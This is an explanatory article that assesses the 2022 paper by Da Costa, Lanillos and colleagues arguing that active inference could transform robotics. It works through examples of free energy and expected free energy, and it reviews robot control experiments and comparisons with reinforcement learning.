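# Active inference for robots: the 2022 case made by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues

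## What the 2022 paper claims and the ideas behind it

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and co-workers proposed in the 2000s as a general account of the brain. In this theory, an agent, whether animal or machine, has an internal model of its surroundings and acts to reduce the mismatch between what it senses and what it predicts or prefers. In *How Active Inference Could Help Revolutionise Robotics*, Da Costa, Lanillos and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers can use the theory to build safe and explainable robots that perceive, move, plan and learn.

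The paper, published in the journal *Entropy*, has seven pages, one figure, 59 references, no equations and no new experiment. It is a perspective in which the authors bring together earlier results, many of them their own, and set out what they expect to follow. The text is tentative, like the "could" in the title. The authors "envisage" applications and write that wearable devices "should" benefit.

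Lancelot Da Costa and Pablo Lanillos are equal first authors, so the claims are joint ones. Lanillos, a roboticist then at Radboud University in the Netherlands, co-wrote several of the robot studies that the paper cites. Da Costa, a mathematician, wrote his thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), at Imperial College London under Grigorios Pavliotis and Friston. In it he recalls concluding that Friston's free-energy principle, the more general theory behind active inference, was "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous foundations. He devoted most of his doctoral work to supplying them. He leaves nearly all the applications to artificial intelligence, including the robotics paper, out of the thesis, and at the end he names scaling active inference to complex robotics problems as a challenge for the future.

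### Hidden states, beliefs and free energy

A household robot clearing a table has to lift a mug and needs to know whether it is full, but its camera cannot see over the rim. The mug's contents are a hidden state, a fact about the world that the robot has to infer. It infers them from an observation, in this case a reading from a force sensor in its wrist. A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden states x and observations y. It combines a prior p(x), the probability of each state before any reading, with a likelihood p(y|x), the probability of each reading in each state. For tasks that unfold over time, *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) adds the probability of each next state given the present state and the action taken.

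Suppose that three mugs in ten are full, and that the sensor reads "heavy" for 90 per cent of full mugs and 10 per cent of empty ones. It now reads "heavy". Bayes' rule gives the updated probabilities:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

The denominator is the overall probability of a heavy reading, which is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The probability that the mug is full is therefore 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79.

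The trouble lies in that denominator. It is a sum over every possible hidden state, and a kitchen described by only thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion of them. Variational inference, a standard method in statistics and machine learning, gets round the sum. The robot starts from an approximate belief q(x), where "belief" means no more than a probability distribution, and adjusts it so as to lower the variational free energy:

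F = KL[q(x) || p(x|y)] − ln p(y)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, so F is at least −ln p(y). This lower bound is the observation's surprise, a technical term for how improbable the observation is under the model. Once a reading has arrived, its surprise is fixed, so lowering F can only reduce the divergence, which brings q closer to the exact Bayesian answer. The formula still contains p(y), which is hard to compute, but it can be rearranged into the average, under q, of ln q(x) − ln p(x, y), which the robot can compute from its belief and its model alone.

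In the mug example, the surprise is −ln 0.34, or 1.08. If the robot ignores the reading and keeps its old belief of 0.3 that the mug is full, its free energy is 1.64. If it updates to the Bayesian answer of 0.79, its free energy falls to 1.08, exactly the surprise. If it becomes certain that the mug is full, its free energy is 1.31.

Why certainty does worse is easier to see from another arrangement of the same formula, which Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Dynamics under Active Inference*, set out as complexity minus accuracy:

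F = KL[q(x) || p(x)] − E_q[ln p(y|x)]

Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the reading. Being certain that the object is heavy would best account for a heavy reading, but it would move the belief further from the prior than one noisy reading justifies. Two of the proposed robot applications, context adaptation and wearable devices, rely on this trade-off.

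### Goals as prior preferences

So far the robot only perceives. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an agent by trial and error, the designer would now add a reward signal for the agent to maximise. In active inference, the designer instead expresses the goal as probabilities, called prior preferences. "Mug in the dishwasher, floor dry" might get a probability of 0.99 and "coffee on the floor" a probability of 0.001. The spill then has a surprise of 6.9 and the tidy outcome one of 0.01, so a robot that acts to avoid surprise will carry the mug level. The 2012 paper *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* showed in detail how prior beliefs can replace the cost functions of conventional control theory. In the 2020 synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues call these preferences an "optimism bias" in the model.

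Taken literally, the device could lead to wishful thinking, since a robot that expects a dry floor might infer that the floor is dry. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by describing an agent completely with two models. A prediction model covers what will happen under each course of action, and a preference model covers what the agent would like to happen. A plan's score, called its expected free energy, is good when the two models agree and when the plan will bring informative observations. The logarithm of an outcome's probability under the preference model serves as its reward, so a designer who already has a reward function can convert it into preferences, but must still decide how much worse a spill is than a mug left on the table.

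### The four technical claims

Da Costa and colleagues group the technical benefits for robots under four headings, the first of which is state tracking. Filters that Friston and others built for brain-imaging data let a robot revise its estimates of past, present and future states as sensor readings come in. The robot weights each sensor in proportion to its precision (the inverse of its variance), which it estimates as it goes, so a blurred camera counts less than a steady joint sensor. The authors present these filters as extending the Kalman filter, the standard engineering tool for tracking, to non-linear systems and to signals whose future depends on more than their present state.

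Da Costa and colleagues argue that active inference suits adaptive and shared control because a generative model specifies the states the robot should return to, so its behaviour should withstand noise, outside disturbances and changes in its own body. The evidence comes from experiments on a humanoid robot and industrial manipulators. Under shared control, a human operator could make the high-level decisions and leave low-level movement to the robot, and this division could be adjusted during the task.

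On learning and grounding, the authors argue that a robot that seeks out informative data can learn from few examples, and that a model fitted this way will organise its knowledge into layers and separate modules. Under specification, safety and explainability, they point out that the user can write the robot's goals into the model as priors, watch its planning online and take back control. The model can also be a directed graph that shows the causal relations between the things it represents. The references under these last two headings are to theory and surveys, not robot experiments. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues still cite the robotics paper when they write that an explicit world model enables safe and explainable decisions.

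The paper's discussion is a better guide than its abstract, which claims more than the body supports. In the abstract, Da Costa and colleagues credit active inference systems with "state-of-the-art performance in several robotics settings", but they give no benchmark score with the claim. In the introduction, they concede that nobody has scaled active inference as far as deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks on reward. They add that in numerical studies active inference does at least as well in simple environments and better in volatile or ambiguous ones. One of the two studies cited for better performance concerns multi-armed bandits, an abstract problem of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. In the discussion, they describe the application of active inference as "in its early days" and say it still has to be shown to work outside the laboratory.

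### The six applications and their evidence

The claim that active inference can produce robots that adapt to context has the strongest support. The argument rests on the complexity term, because a system that maximises accuracy alone may overfit to the conditions in which it learned. A surgical robot, for instance, might then perform badly on a new patient. Da Costa and colleagues cite the humanoid experiment as evidence of adaptation, but the surgical example is an illustration that no trial has tested.

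Da Costa and colleagues describe safer robots as ones that choose actions that minimise risk and ambiguity, and ask the user for help when unsure. Their main reference for minimising risk is theoretical. Alongside it they cite one robot study, Chame and Tani's *Cognitive and motor compliance in intentional human-robot interaction* (2019), which used the humanoid Torobo to investigate how far a robot yields, in its movements and its intentions, when a person physically interacts with it. Yielding to a person's push is useful for safety, but it is different from weighing the risks of a plan.

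The evidence on social and collaborative robots is more mixed than the paper's confident wording suggests. Da Costa and colleagues write that active inference robots model other agents' intentions in order to predict their actions. For prediction, they cite *Leading or Following?* by Wirkuttis and Tani (2021), who simulated pairs of robots imitating each other, with no human involved, and varied how strongly training penalised the complexity term. A robot with the weaker penalty tended to lead, one with the stronger penalty tended to follow, and the pair synchronised well once those roles had settled. For understanding intentions, they cite *Active Inference Through Energy Minimization in Multimodal Affective Human–Robot Interaction* by Horii and Nagai (2021), whose method lets a robot with limited resources pick the most informative signals, such as a face or a gesture, for estimating a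 person's emotional state. Estimating emotion is less than understanding intention, and even doing both would fall far short of what the robot nurses and companions that Da Costa and colleagues have in mind would need.

The other three applications rest on theory, simulation or analogy. Regulatory devices are the most concrete. A model that predicts disturbances could act before they arrive instead of correcting them afterwards, and the authors suggest an artificial pancreas, a device that regulates blood sugar in a closed loop. They cite simulations of bodily regulation and robots that cope with external disturbances, but no test on an artificial organ. In neurotechnology, they reason that algorithms resembling the brain's own should connect to it more easily, in prosthetics, implants and perhaps seizure prediction. By their own account, the work so far consists of testable hypotheses about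 deep brain stimulation. The case for wearable devices such as exoskeletons depends on a claim about energy, which drew the sharpest comment in peer review.

### The energy argument and the referees

Da Costa and colleagues write that belief updating under active inference is "energetically efficient" and should therefore suit wearable devices. They reason that minimising free energy keeps complexity low, where complexity is the distance from the prior to the updated belief, and that moving a belief takes computation and so energy. In the mug example, the best belief has a complexity of 0.52, compared with 1.20 for certainty.

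The last step is the weak one. The 2021 work on neural dynamics supports it with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information (Boltzmann's constant times temperature times ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature). Da Costa and colleagues then simulated a rat in a maze and an abstract rule-learning task, using the length of the path that the agent's beliefs took as a proxy for energy throughout. They compared this path with that of natural gradient descent, an algorithm known for short routes, and concluded that the neural dynamics of active inference are metabolically efficient.

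In a report published by *Entropy*, the first referee of Da Costa and colleagues' paper recommended publication but called its use of Landauer's principle "wrong or misleading". The referee wrote that even state-of-the-art experiments give off several orders of magnitude more heat than the principle's minimum, so the minimum has no bearing on practical devices. In the published version, Da Costa and colleagues no longer name the principle, but they keep the conclusion and simply state the link from belief movement to energy.

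Later work supports the referee's main point. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith (2024), in *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit*, separate variational free energy, a statistical quantity, from the thermodynamic free energy that a device draws from its battery. They accept an earlier result that good predictions save energy by helping a system avoid changes of state that use a lot of it, and they put modern semiconductors much closer to Landauer's limit than the referee does. But in their account, a conventional computer uses energy for every irreversible step it takes. A processor that multiplies large tables of probabilities uses energy for the multiplications even if the belief ends up unchanged.

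Those tables grow quickly with the number of hidden factors, and six factors of ten values each require a million entries for every reading a single sensor can give. In *A Hardware-oriented Approach for Efficient Active Inference Computation and Deployment*, Pižurica, Milović and colleagues (2025) name computing and memory demands as obstacles to running active inference on small devices. They reorganised one core calculation in pymdp, a widely used software library, and ran it on an Nvidia Jetson board made for robots. It ran more than twice as fast and used up to 35 per cent less memory. They did not measure energy use, and the board is high-end. They plan to use ultra-low-power hardware, which would suit a wearable, but have not yet done so. For now, the efficiency claim for wearables applies a conjecture about brains to machines that compute differently.

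The second referee, who claimed no expertise in the field, could not see what was new, since the cited publications already proposed using active inference in robots. The referee also found the sections short and asked for mathematics to accompany the figure and an equation that the draft mentioned but did not explain. Da Costa and colleagues removed the equation and referred readers elsewhere for the details. The referee then said that most of the suggestions had been met, and the paper appeared forty days after submission, in a special issue on applying the free-energy principle.

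The question about novelty was fair. In *Active inference and robot control* (2016), Pio-Lopez, Nizard, Friston and colleagues had already used active inference to steer the seven-jointed arm of a simulated PR2 robot. They varied the noise in its vision and its sense of joint position to find out when control stayed accurate. Lanillos and others had also surveyed the whole field only weeks before the 2022 paper's submission. The 2022 paper added the catalogue of applications and the argument that a single kind of model could serve them all.

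## Sensing and moving by reducing one prediction error

The 2022 paper makes four technical claims, of which those about state tracking and adaptive control have the most robot experiments behind them. Both rely on a control loop in which a robot lowers a single quantity, its variational free energy, by revising its belief about where its body is and by moving its body. Most robots instead use separate components for these jobs. A filter estimates each joint's position from the sensors, and a controller compares the estimate with the target and computes a command.

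### One joint, step by step

Suppose that one joint of a robot arm has to turn from an angle of 0 to an angle of 1 radian. An encoder, the sensor on the joint, supplies a reading y, and the robot has a belief μ about the angle. Pezzato, Ferrari and Hernández Corbato (2019), in *A Novel Adaptive Controller for Robot Manipulators Based on Active Inference*, simplify the free energy by assuming that all errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and by treating the belief as a single best guess. What remains, apart from a constant, is half the sum of the squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision. With a sensor precision of 4 and a goal precision of 1, and ignoring velocity, this gives

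F = ½ × 4 × (y − μ)² + ½ × 1 × (1 − μ)²

The first term grows when the belief differs from the encoder reading, and the second when it differs from the goal. The goal is expressed as a prior preference, which means that in the robot's model the joint tends towards 1.

Perception comes first. With the reading and the belief both at 0, F is 0.5. The robot then uses gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly shifts the belief a little in whichever direction lowers F. The belief settles at the average of reading and target, weighted by precision:

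μ = (4 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 0.2

Here F is 0.4, and no other belief would lower it while the joint stays where it is.

The second descent is over the motor command, which affects F only by changing the reading. At this point F falls at a rate of 0.8 per radian as the reading rises, so the controller increases the command. An exact calculation would also need to include how much a given torque changes the reading, which depends on the arm's posture and load. Pezzato and colleagues use only the sign of that change, since a positive torque on a joint always adds to that joint's angle and speed. Their controller therefore contains no model of the arm's masses that could become inaccurate when the arm picks up something heavy.

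As the joint turns, the belief stays ahead of it. At a reading of 0.5, the belief is 0.6, and the error that drives the motor has halved from 0.2 to 0.1. At a reading of 1, the reading, belief and target agree, F is zero and the command stops changing. In every cycle, a real controller updates both the belief and the command by one small step, without waiting for the belief to settle. It also tracks velocity, and the goal becomes an expectation that the joint will approach the target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance.

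All this takes little computation. The controller that Pezzato and colleagues built runs a thousand times a second on an ordinary laptop. In an earlier master's thesis at Delft, which used Friston's brain-imaging software to control a simulated arm, each step took about a second.

### A belief that runs ahead of the joint

In the example, the joint is at 0 and the encoder correctly reads 0, but the belief is 0.2. The method needs this discrepancy to move the arm, which is what engineers find hardest to accept about it. The belief stays wrong until the joint arrives, and other parts of the robot may need the true position on the way, for instance to avoid a collision. *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* (Baioumy, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) illustrated the problem with a simulated mass on a spring and no motor force. When the estimate was pulled strongly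 towards the goal, it stayed near the goal while the mass was somewhere else.

They also found two less obvious problems. When the controller learns the variance of its sensors as it runs, the learned variance settles far above the encoder's real noise because it also includes the distance to the target, so the precision no longer describes the sensor. Tuning is also harder, since each precision affects both the estimate and the movement. In the one-joint example, raising the goal precision from 1 to 4 moves the first belief from 0.2 to 0.5 and makes the push on the motor two and a half times as strong.

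Baioumy and colleagues saw the same effect with the Panda, Franka Emika's seven-jointed industrial arm. When they tripled one goal precision in the controller from Delft, the arm oscillated without settling and the mean error rose from 0.028 to 0.088. They then let the controller adjust its sensor precisions and its expected speed of approach by further descent on F, and the error fell to 0.025. With payloads of one to three kilograms, this self-tuning version had errors of about 0.02, compared with 0.024 to 0.029 for the original. They do not say whether these figures come from a real or a simulated arm. They define the error as the distance from the target to the belief, which is smaller than the distance from the target to the joint whenever the belief is biased towards the goal.

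The usual reply is to add the action to the model. The standard model relates only states and observations, so a goal can affect the motor command only by shifting the belief. If the model has a separate variable for the action, the goal can affect the command directly and the belief can follow the sensors. In the example, the belief would stay at 0 and the full distance of 1 would determine the command. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021), a survey whose eleven authors include several builders of these controllers, lists the biased belief as an open problem and this change as a potential solution. Later tests on a real arm support the change, but it also brings the design closer to the conventional split between estimator and controller that active inference was meant to replace.

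### The relation to PI control

A PI (proportional–integral) controller, which is standard in industry, adds two terms. One is proportional to the current distance from the target, and the other to that distance accumulated over time. The accumulated term keeps growing until it overcomes a constant disturbance, such as an unexpected weight. A PID controller adds a third term for how fast the distance is changing.

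The one-joint example already includes integral control. The belief always settles one fifth of the way from the reading to the target, so the error is (1 − y)/5, and the command grows at a rate proportional to the remaining distance. The velocity terms left out of the example supply the proportional control.

Baioumy and colleagues derived how the full controller relates to PID control. They introduced a time constant, τ, which sets how quickly the joint approaches its target in the controller's model. As τ approaches zero, the belief coincides with the target and the controller becomes a PI controller, with gains proportional to the sensor precisions. As τ approaches infinity, the goal no longer influences the controller, and only a filter remains. The Delft version corresponds to τ = 1. The controller becomes a full PID controller, with a derivative term, only if the model tracks a further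 order of motion.

This result gives engineers a probabilistic interpretation of gains that they often set by trial and error. It also makes some of the experiments less novel. If a simple active inference controller can hold an unknown load, that may be largely because of the integral action it shares with PI control. A convincing test would compare it with a well-tuned classical controller, or test an ability that a PI loop lacks, such as combining several senses.

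### Correcting a humanoid's reach by sight

Oliver, Lanillos and Cheng (2019), in *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots*, tested such a combination on the iCub, a child-sized humanoid. The robot's belief covered three joints of the right arm and one of the torso. Its model used this belief to predict the encoder readings and where the cameras should see a marker on its hand. The robot used the errors in both predictions to correct the belief and drive the motors, while the goal shifted the predicted hand position towards an object.

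The researchers had the robot move its hand to the eight corners of an imaginary box. For comparison, they used the iCub's own inverse kinematics software, which uses the robot's geometry to calculate the joint angles that should put the hand at a given point. The mean error was 0.67 cm with active inference and 1.69 cm with inverse kinematics. But the real iCub departs from its geometric model, partly because of play in its motors, and only the active inference version used the cameras to correct for this. The researchers also scored both methods against positions from the same cameras. The result is good evidence for visual feedback but weaker evidence for active inference. A fairer comparison would be with visual servoing, an established technique that steers a robot by the error in its camera image.

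In a second experiment, the robot reached for each of four points ten times while the researchers added random errors to its encoder readings, with standard deviations of 10, 20 and 40 degrees. At 10 degrees the paths hardly changed. At 40 degrees the arm oscillated, approached in wrong directions and arrived late. Without added errors, the robot missed some points when it used only its encoders and took longer paths when it used only vision, so combining the two helped.

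This tolerance depended on the settings, and the robot failed under heavy noise when the assumed encoder variance was too low. Oliver and colleagues tuned the variances and gains by hand, and they call this robot-specific tuning the biggest obstacle to wider use. Because they kept these values fixed, the experiment did not test the claim that a robot can estimate its sensors' precision while it operates.

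The robot can also mistake another marker for its own hand. When a person held a copy of the hand marker on a tool and moved it sideways, the robot moved its arm the opposite way to compensate. Oliver and colleagues compare this to the rubber-hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own. The same behaviour would be a fault in a factory robot, though it is an interesting prediction for people who study the brain.

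### Unknown loads on an industrial arm

The strongest early evidence for adaptation comes from the Panda experiment by Pezzato and colleagues. They compared their controller with a model reference adaptive controller, which adjusts its gains during movement so each joint follows a chosen response. Neither method needs a model of the arm's dynamics. They tuned both controllers in simulation on a deliberately poor copy of the arm, with box-shaped links and random errors of 20 per cent in their masses, then transferred them to the real arm.

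The adaptive controller could not control the real arm and immediately triggered a safety stop. One reason was that it had been tuned in simulation to counteract gravity, which the real arm already compensates for, so it reacted too strongly. The researchers had to retune 63 parameters to make it work. Their active inference controller completed the pick-and-place movements without retuning, though with some jitter at the start, mainly in the sixth joint. It has six parameters in total, regardless of how many joints the arm has.

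In the next test, the robot moved a nearly empty water bottle and then a full one of about 0.7 kg. Pezzato and colleagues retuned their own controller as well for this test, to remove the jitter. Both methods adapted to the heavier bottle, with active inference oscillating less. However, it moved further off course when releasing the full bottle, because it was more compliant. The transfer is impressive against this rival, but the rival's design dates from 1991. The team also had no formal proof that their controller is stable, which matters for a machine that works near people.

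Meo and Lanillos (2021), in *Multimodal VAE Active Inference Controller*, added a camera. They trained a neural network on 500,000 images of the arm, paired with joint angles, to compress both into one hidden state and predict both from it. University restrictions kept them from using the real robot, so all their results come from simulation. Over 1,000 random goals in ideal conditions, the Panda's factory controller was the fastest and most accurate. With noisy joint sensors, the new controller had the lowest error. It also performed best when they raised gravity to 24.79 m/s², the value on Jupiter, and when they cut the stiffness of the motors from 0.61 to 0.01 newton metres per radian. In both cases, the factory controller oscillated around some of its targets.

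Meo, Franzese and colleagues followed up on a real Panda in *Adaptation through prediction* (2021). They could not repeat the gravity test, so they attached a half-full water bottle to the arm, tied an elastic band between two of its links, pushed the arm by hand and added noise to its joint readings. They tested two new versions, one that also predicts the position of the robot's hand and one that also predicts camera images, without retuning between conditions. The table gives the root-mean-square joint error over the whole run, in thousandths of a radian.

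| Condition | Original active inference | Unbiased version | With hand position | With images | Impedance control | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 24.1 |
| Water bottle | 7.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 19.5 | 44.3 |
| Elastic band | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 15.4 | 33.1 |
| Pushes by a person | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 9.8 | 220 |

The unbiased version, which has the action in its model, beat the original in every row. An accurate belief therefore did not make its movements less accurate, although it did overshoot its targets. The extra senses improved only slightly on the unbiased version, except with the elastic band. With added sensor noise, Meo and colleagues report the lowest error for the version with images, at 2.4 for the whole run. But their figures for the two halves of that run average 3.3, which would put it barely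 ahead of the version with hand position.

The two classical controllers are weak baselines. Both missed their targets noticeably even when nothing disturbed the arm. The researchers attribute this to errors in the model of the arm's dynamics, and therefore discuss only the controllers' general behaviour. Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of movement ahead, ran at only ten cycles a second. Impedance control makes a joint behave like a damped spring, so a constant load leaves it displaced. An integral term would remove that displacement, but neither study on the real Panda included a plain PI or PID controller.

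Using the camera slowed the loop from 1,000 cycles a second to 120. Without the camera, the arm also moved more smoothly, and the undisturbed error hardly changed. The researchers also needed a black background for the network to predict its images well. The 2021 survey notes that, in general, active inference does not require an exact model of the forces in the arm, but engineers then face the difficulty of designing or learning a good generative model and suitable preferences.

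### Noise that persists

One claimed advance over the Kalman filter is in handling disturbances that persist, such as wind. The standard filter assumes white noise, in which each disturbance is independent of the last. Wind is what engineers call coloured noise, because a gust that pushes a drone now will probably still be pushing it a tenth of a second later.

Ajith Anil Meera and Martijn Wisse, at Delft University of Technology, applied one of the brain-imaging filters to the problem. The filter tracks a signal's value along with its velocity, acceleration and further derivatives, sometimes up to the sixth. When noise varies smoothly, these derivatives carry information about it that a standard filter discards. According to Lanillos and colleagues, whose survey Meera and Wisse co-wrote, the method estimated hidden states under coloured noise better than a Kalman filter in a test on a real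 system. It also learned a model of a quadrotor flying in wind that predicted the drone's output more accurately than models fitted by other leading methods.

These tests are some of the best support for the state-tracking claim, but they have limits. The theory behind them covers linear systems, while the 2022 paper also includes non-linear ones, and the drone work concerned perception, not control. The estimates are very sensitive to how smooth the designer assumes the noise to be, especially when the noise is not very smooth. The survey also leaves open whether higher derivatives are worth the effort, since an engineer could instead add a model of the noise to an ordinary filter.

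### Control from images alone

If a robot loses its joint sensors and has only a camera, the prediction error becomes the difference between a predicted picture and a target picture, and gradient descent can get stuck. For example, if the pictures show a white arm on a black background and the arm's two positions don't overlap, a small movement leaves the difference almost unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show which way to move the arm. Earlier image-only controllers worked reliably only when the arm started close to its goal.

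In *Stabilizing the Convergence of Pixel-Based Deep Active Inference Controllers*, Nagatsuka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2025) blurred the observed, predicted and target images. Blurring spreads out each shape, so distant shapes begin to overlap and the error again indicates which way to move. A constant blur caused new failures because it removed detail and sometimes sent the controller away from its target. They therefore started with a strong blur and weakened it as the images came to match.

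They tested the method in two simulations, with 100 trials of a movable camera and 72 of a two-jointed arm. From the hardest starting positions, the camera's median final distance from its target fell from about 25 units to almost zero. The arm's fell from about 2 radians to almost zero for starting errors of up to 1.4 radians. Some runs still diverged. The researchers set the rate of sharpening by hand and describe their rule for the blur as an engineering heuristic that does not fully follow from the free-energy principle. The backgrounds were plain, and the researchers warn that in a cluttered scene blurring could mix the arm with whatever is behind it.

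None of these experiments is an independent comparison with a strong modern controller tuned by people who know it well. In the iCub and Panda studies, the developers ran the comparisons with classical methods. Lanillos co-wrote three of those four studies, and Pezzato co-wrote the other one and the hardware follow-up. Nagatsuka and colleagues, at Tohoku University in Japan, are outside the European groups that built the iCub and Panda controllers, but they compared their method only with earlier active inference controllers.

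## Planning and exploring with expected free energy

The controllers in the last section move a joint or a hand to a preset target. They respond to the current prediction error, so they cannot compare plans by their future results. For planning, active inference uses expected free energy, which scores a plan by its likely outcomes and by what the robot would learn from them. Da Costa and colleagues say this score gives robots "the right kind of curiosity".

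### Scoring a plan

The expected free energy of a plan is

G = −E[ln p\*(o)] − information gain

Here o is an outcome, p\*(o) is its probability under the robot's prior preferences, and E is the average over the outcomes the robot predicts under the plan. Information gain is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the robot's belief after the outcome and its belief before. A lower G means a better plan. Researchers write G in several ways. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) single out this one in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* because it separates the pursuit of goals from the search for information.

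Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup hidden behind a box. The cup is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a glass stands on the other side. The designer gives a preferred probability of 0.80 to having the cup in hand, 0.001 to knocking over the glass, and 0.0663 each to seeing the cup on the left, seeing it on the right, and seeing nothing. The robot can look behind the box, wait, or reach blindly to one side.

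| Plan | Possible outcomes | Average of −ln p\*(o) | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | Cup seen on the left or on the right | 2.71 | 0.69 | 2.02 |
| Wait | Nothing seen | 2.71 | 0 | 2.71 |
| Reach blindly | Cup in hand or glass knocked over | 3.57 | 0.69 | 2.87 |

Looking reveals which of two equally likely positions is correct, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69. Waiting leads to an outcome that the designer rated just as highly but provides no information, so the two plans differ only in information gain. A blind reach also reveals where the cup was, but it has an even chance of leading to an outcome with a penalty of 6.91. The robot therefore chooses to look rather than wait or reach blindly.

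In practice, many active inference agents choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(−γG), where γ sets how strongly differences in G affect the choice. With γ at 1, this robot would look 52 per cent of the time and reach blindly 22 per cent of the time. With γ at 4, it would look 91 per cent of the time and reach blindly 3 per cent of the time.

The ranking also depends on numbers that the designer has to invent. If the preferred probability of a broken glass rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and those of the three neutral outcomes fall slightly to compensate, the blind reach scores 1.72 and looking scores 2.07, so the robot reaches without looking.

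A fixed two-step plan such as "look, then reach left" is little use, because the robot commits to reaching left before it has looked. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) lets the agent consider what it would believe after each possible observation and choose its next action accordingly. Looking and then reaching for the side where the cup turned out to be adds only 0.22 to the score, for a total of 2.24.

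A robot with no information term would make the same choice here. On preferences alone, looking and then reaching scores 2.94 (lower is better), waiting twice scores 5.43, and any plan that starts with a blind reach scores at least 3.57. The information term matters most when a robot cannot plan far enough ahead to see how the information would be useful.

### Is the exploration term derived or chosen?

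Proponents often present expected free energy as a consequence of the free-energy principle. They argue by contradiction that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to pick plans that will minimise it in future, since otherwise it would not be such an agent. Sajid, Ball and colleagues, including Friston, repeat this argument in *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019) but call it heuristic. They concede that it does not show how to construct the expected free energy, and that researchers typically choose a form that produces both exploration and goal-seeking.

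Millidge and colleagues tested the argument by applying the formula for variational free energy to predicted observations as directly as they could. The resulting quantity rises with information gain, just as variational free energy rises with complexity in perception, so an agent that minimises it pursues its goals while exploring as little as possible. Subtracting the information gain from this quantity yields expected free energy, and they conclude that the exploration term is there "by construction". In the cup example, adding the information gain back raises the score for looking from 2.02 to 2.71, the same as for waiting, and the robot no longer has a reason to look.

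The two sides also disagree about what expected free energy bounds. Friston (2019) states in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* that it is an upper bound on the surprise of a future state, so lowering it would limit the surprise. Millidge and colleagues find that, for an agent that infers accurately, it is a lower bound on expected surprise. Looking behind the box, for example, has an expected surprise of 2.71 and a G of 2.02. Reducing a lower bound does not guarantee that the surprise will fall. Their analysis covers models with discrete time steps, and they acknowledge that the answer might differ in continuous time.

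Later work has not settled the question. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) derives expected free energy from a version of the principle that concerns whole paths through time, but only for systems that meet certain constraints. An engineer would still have to show that a given robot meets those constraints, or adopt expected free energy because it works. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) tries to unify four formulations then in use.

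Da Costa and colleagues also defend expected free energy without relying on the derivation, by arguing that it includes two established theories as special cases. Removing the information gain leaves expected utility, which Bayesian decision theory maximises. If the agent instead prefers all outcomes equally, the formula reduces to the criterion that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 for choosing the most informative experiment. *Active Inference with People* (2026) similarly uses the formula to choose experimental designs while an experiment with human participants is running.

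This is a good reason to regard G as a sensible objective, but it does not show that adding the two parts together is optimal. In decision theory, information already has value because it makes better choices possible later, as in the two-step plan for the cup. Expected free energy assigns value to information in its own right, with a weight that depends on how sharply the designer has specified the preferences.

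### The record against reinforcement learning

In their 2022 paper, Da Costa and colleagues claim that active inference does "at least as well" in simple environments and better in volatile ones. The studies behind this claim use simulations and games, not robots.

In *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021), Marković, Stojić and colleagues simulated each bandit as a row of 10 to 80 slot machines. One machine paid out slightly more than half the time, and the others paid out half the time. They compared active inference with two leading algorithms. Bayesian upper confidence bound picks the machine with the highest plausible payout, and optimistic Thompson sampling draws a random guess for each machine from the agent's beliefs and picks the highest. All the agents learned by the same rule and differed only in how they chose a machine.

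When the payout rates stayed fixed, active inference led at first and then fell behind. With ten machines, its lead lasted about 10,000 plays. Some simulated agents had settled on a wrong machine early and stuck with it. The researchers traced the problem to the fixed strength of the agent's preferences, which sets the balance between exploring and seeking payouts. They tried making this strength decay over time and letting the agent learn it, but neither fixed the problem. Da Costa and colleagues cite this study in support of active inference, but its long-run results contradict the "at least as well" half of their claim, since few environments are simpler than a fixed bandit.

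Active inference did better on changing bandits. When the best machine changed at random, with a 0.5 to 4 per cent chance on each play, it beat both rival algorithms in every condition, although its lead shrank as the task became harder. In a variant that redrew all the payout rates at each change, its lead generally grew with difficulty. But with ten machines and rare changes, the upper-confidence algorithm beat the approximate version of active inference that the researchers used in most tests. They had set the preference strength after inspecting how performance varied with it, choosing 0.1 for fixed bandits and 0.5 for changing ones. The right setting for a robot in an unfamiliar building would not be known in advance.

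Sajid and colleagues used a three-by-three version of FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses ice to fetch a frisbee without falling into a hole. With the frisbee in a fixed place, active inference averaged 99.9 points out of 100. Bayesian reinforcement learning, which keeps track of its uncertainty, averaged 99.8, and simple Q-learning, which only learns a value for each move, averaged 97.8. The researchers then swapped the positions of the frisbee and the hole five times over 500 episodes. Active inference still averaged 98.9, while the other methods fell to between 64 and 66. After the first swap, active inference recovered within one episode, while the others took about forty.

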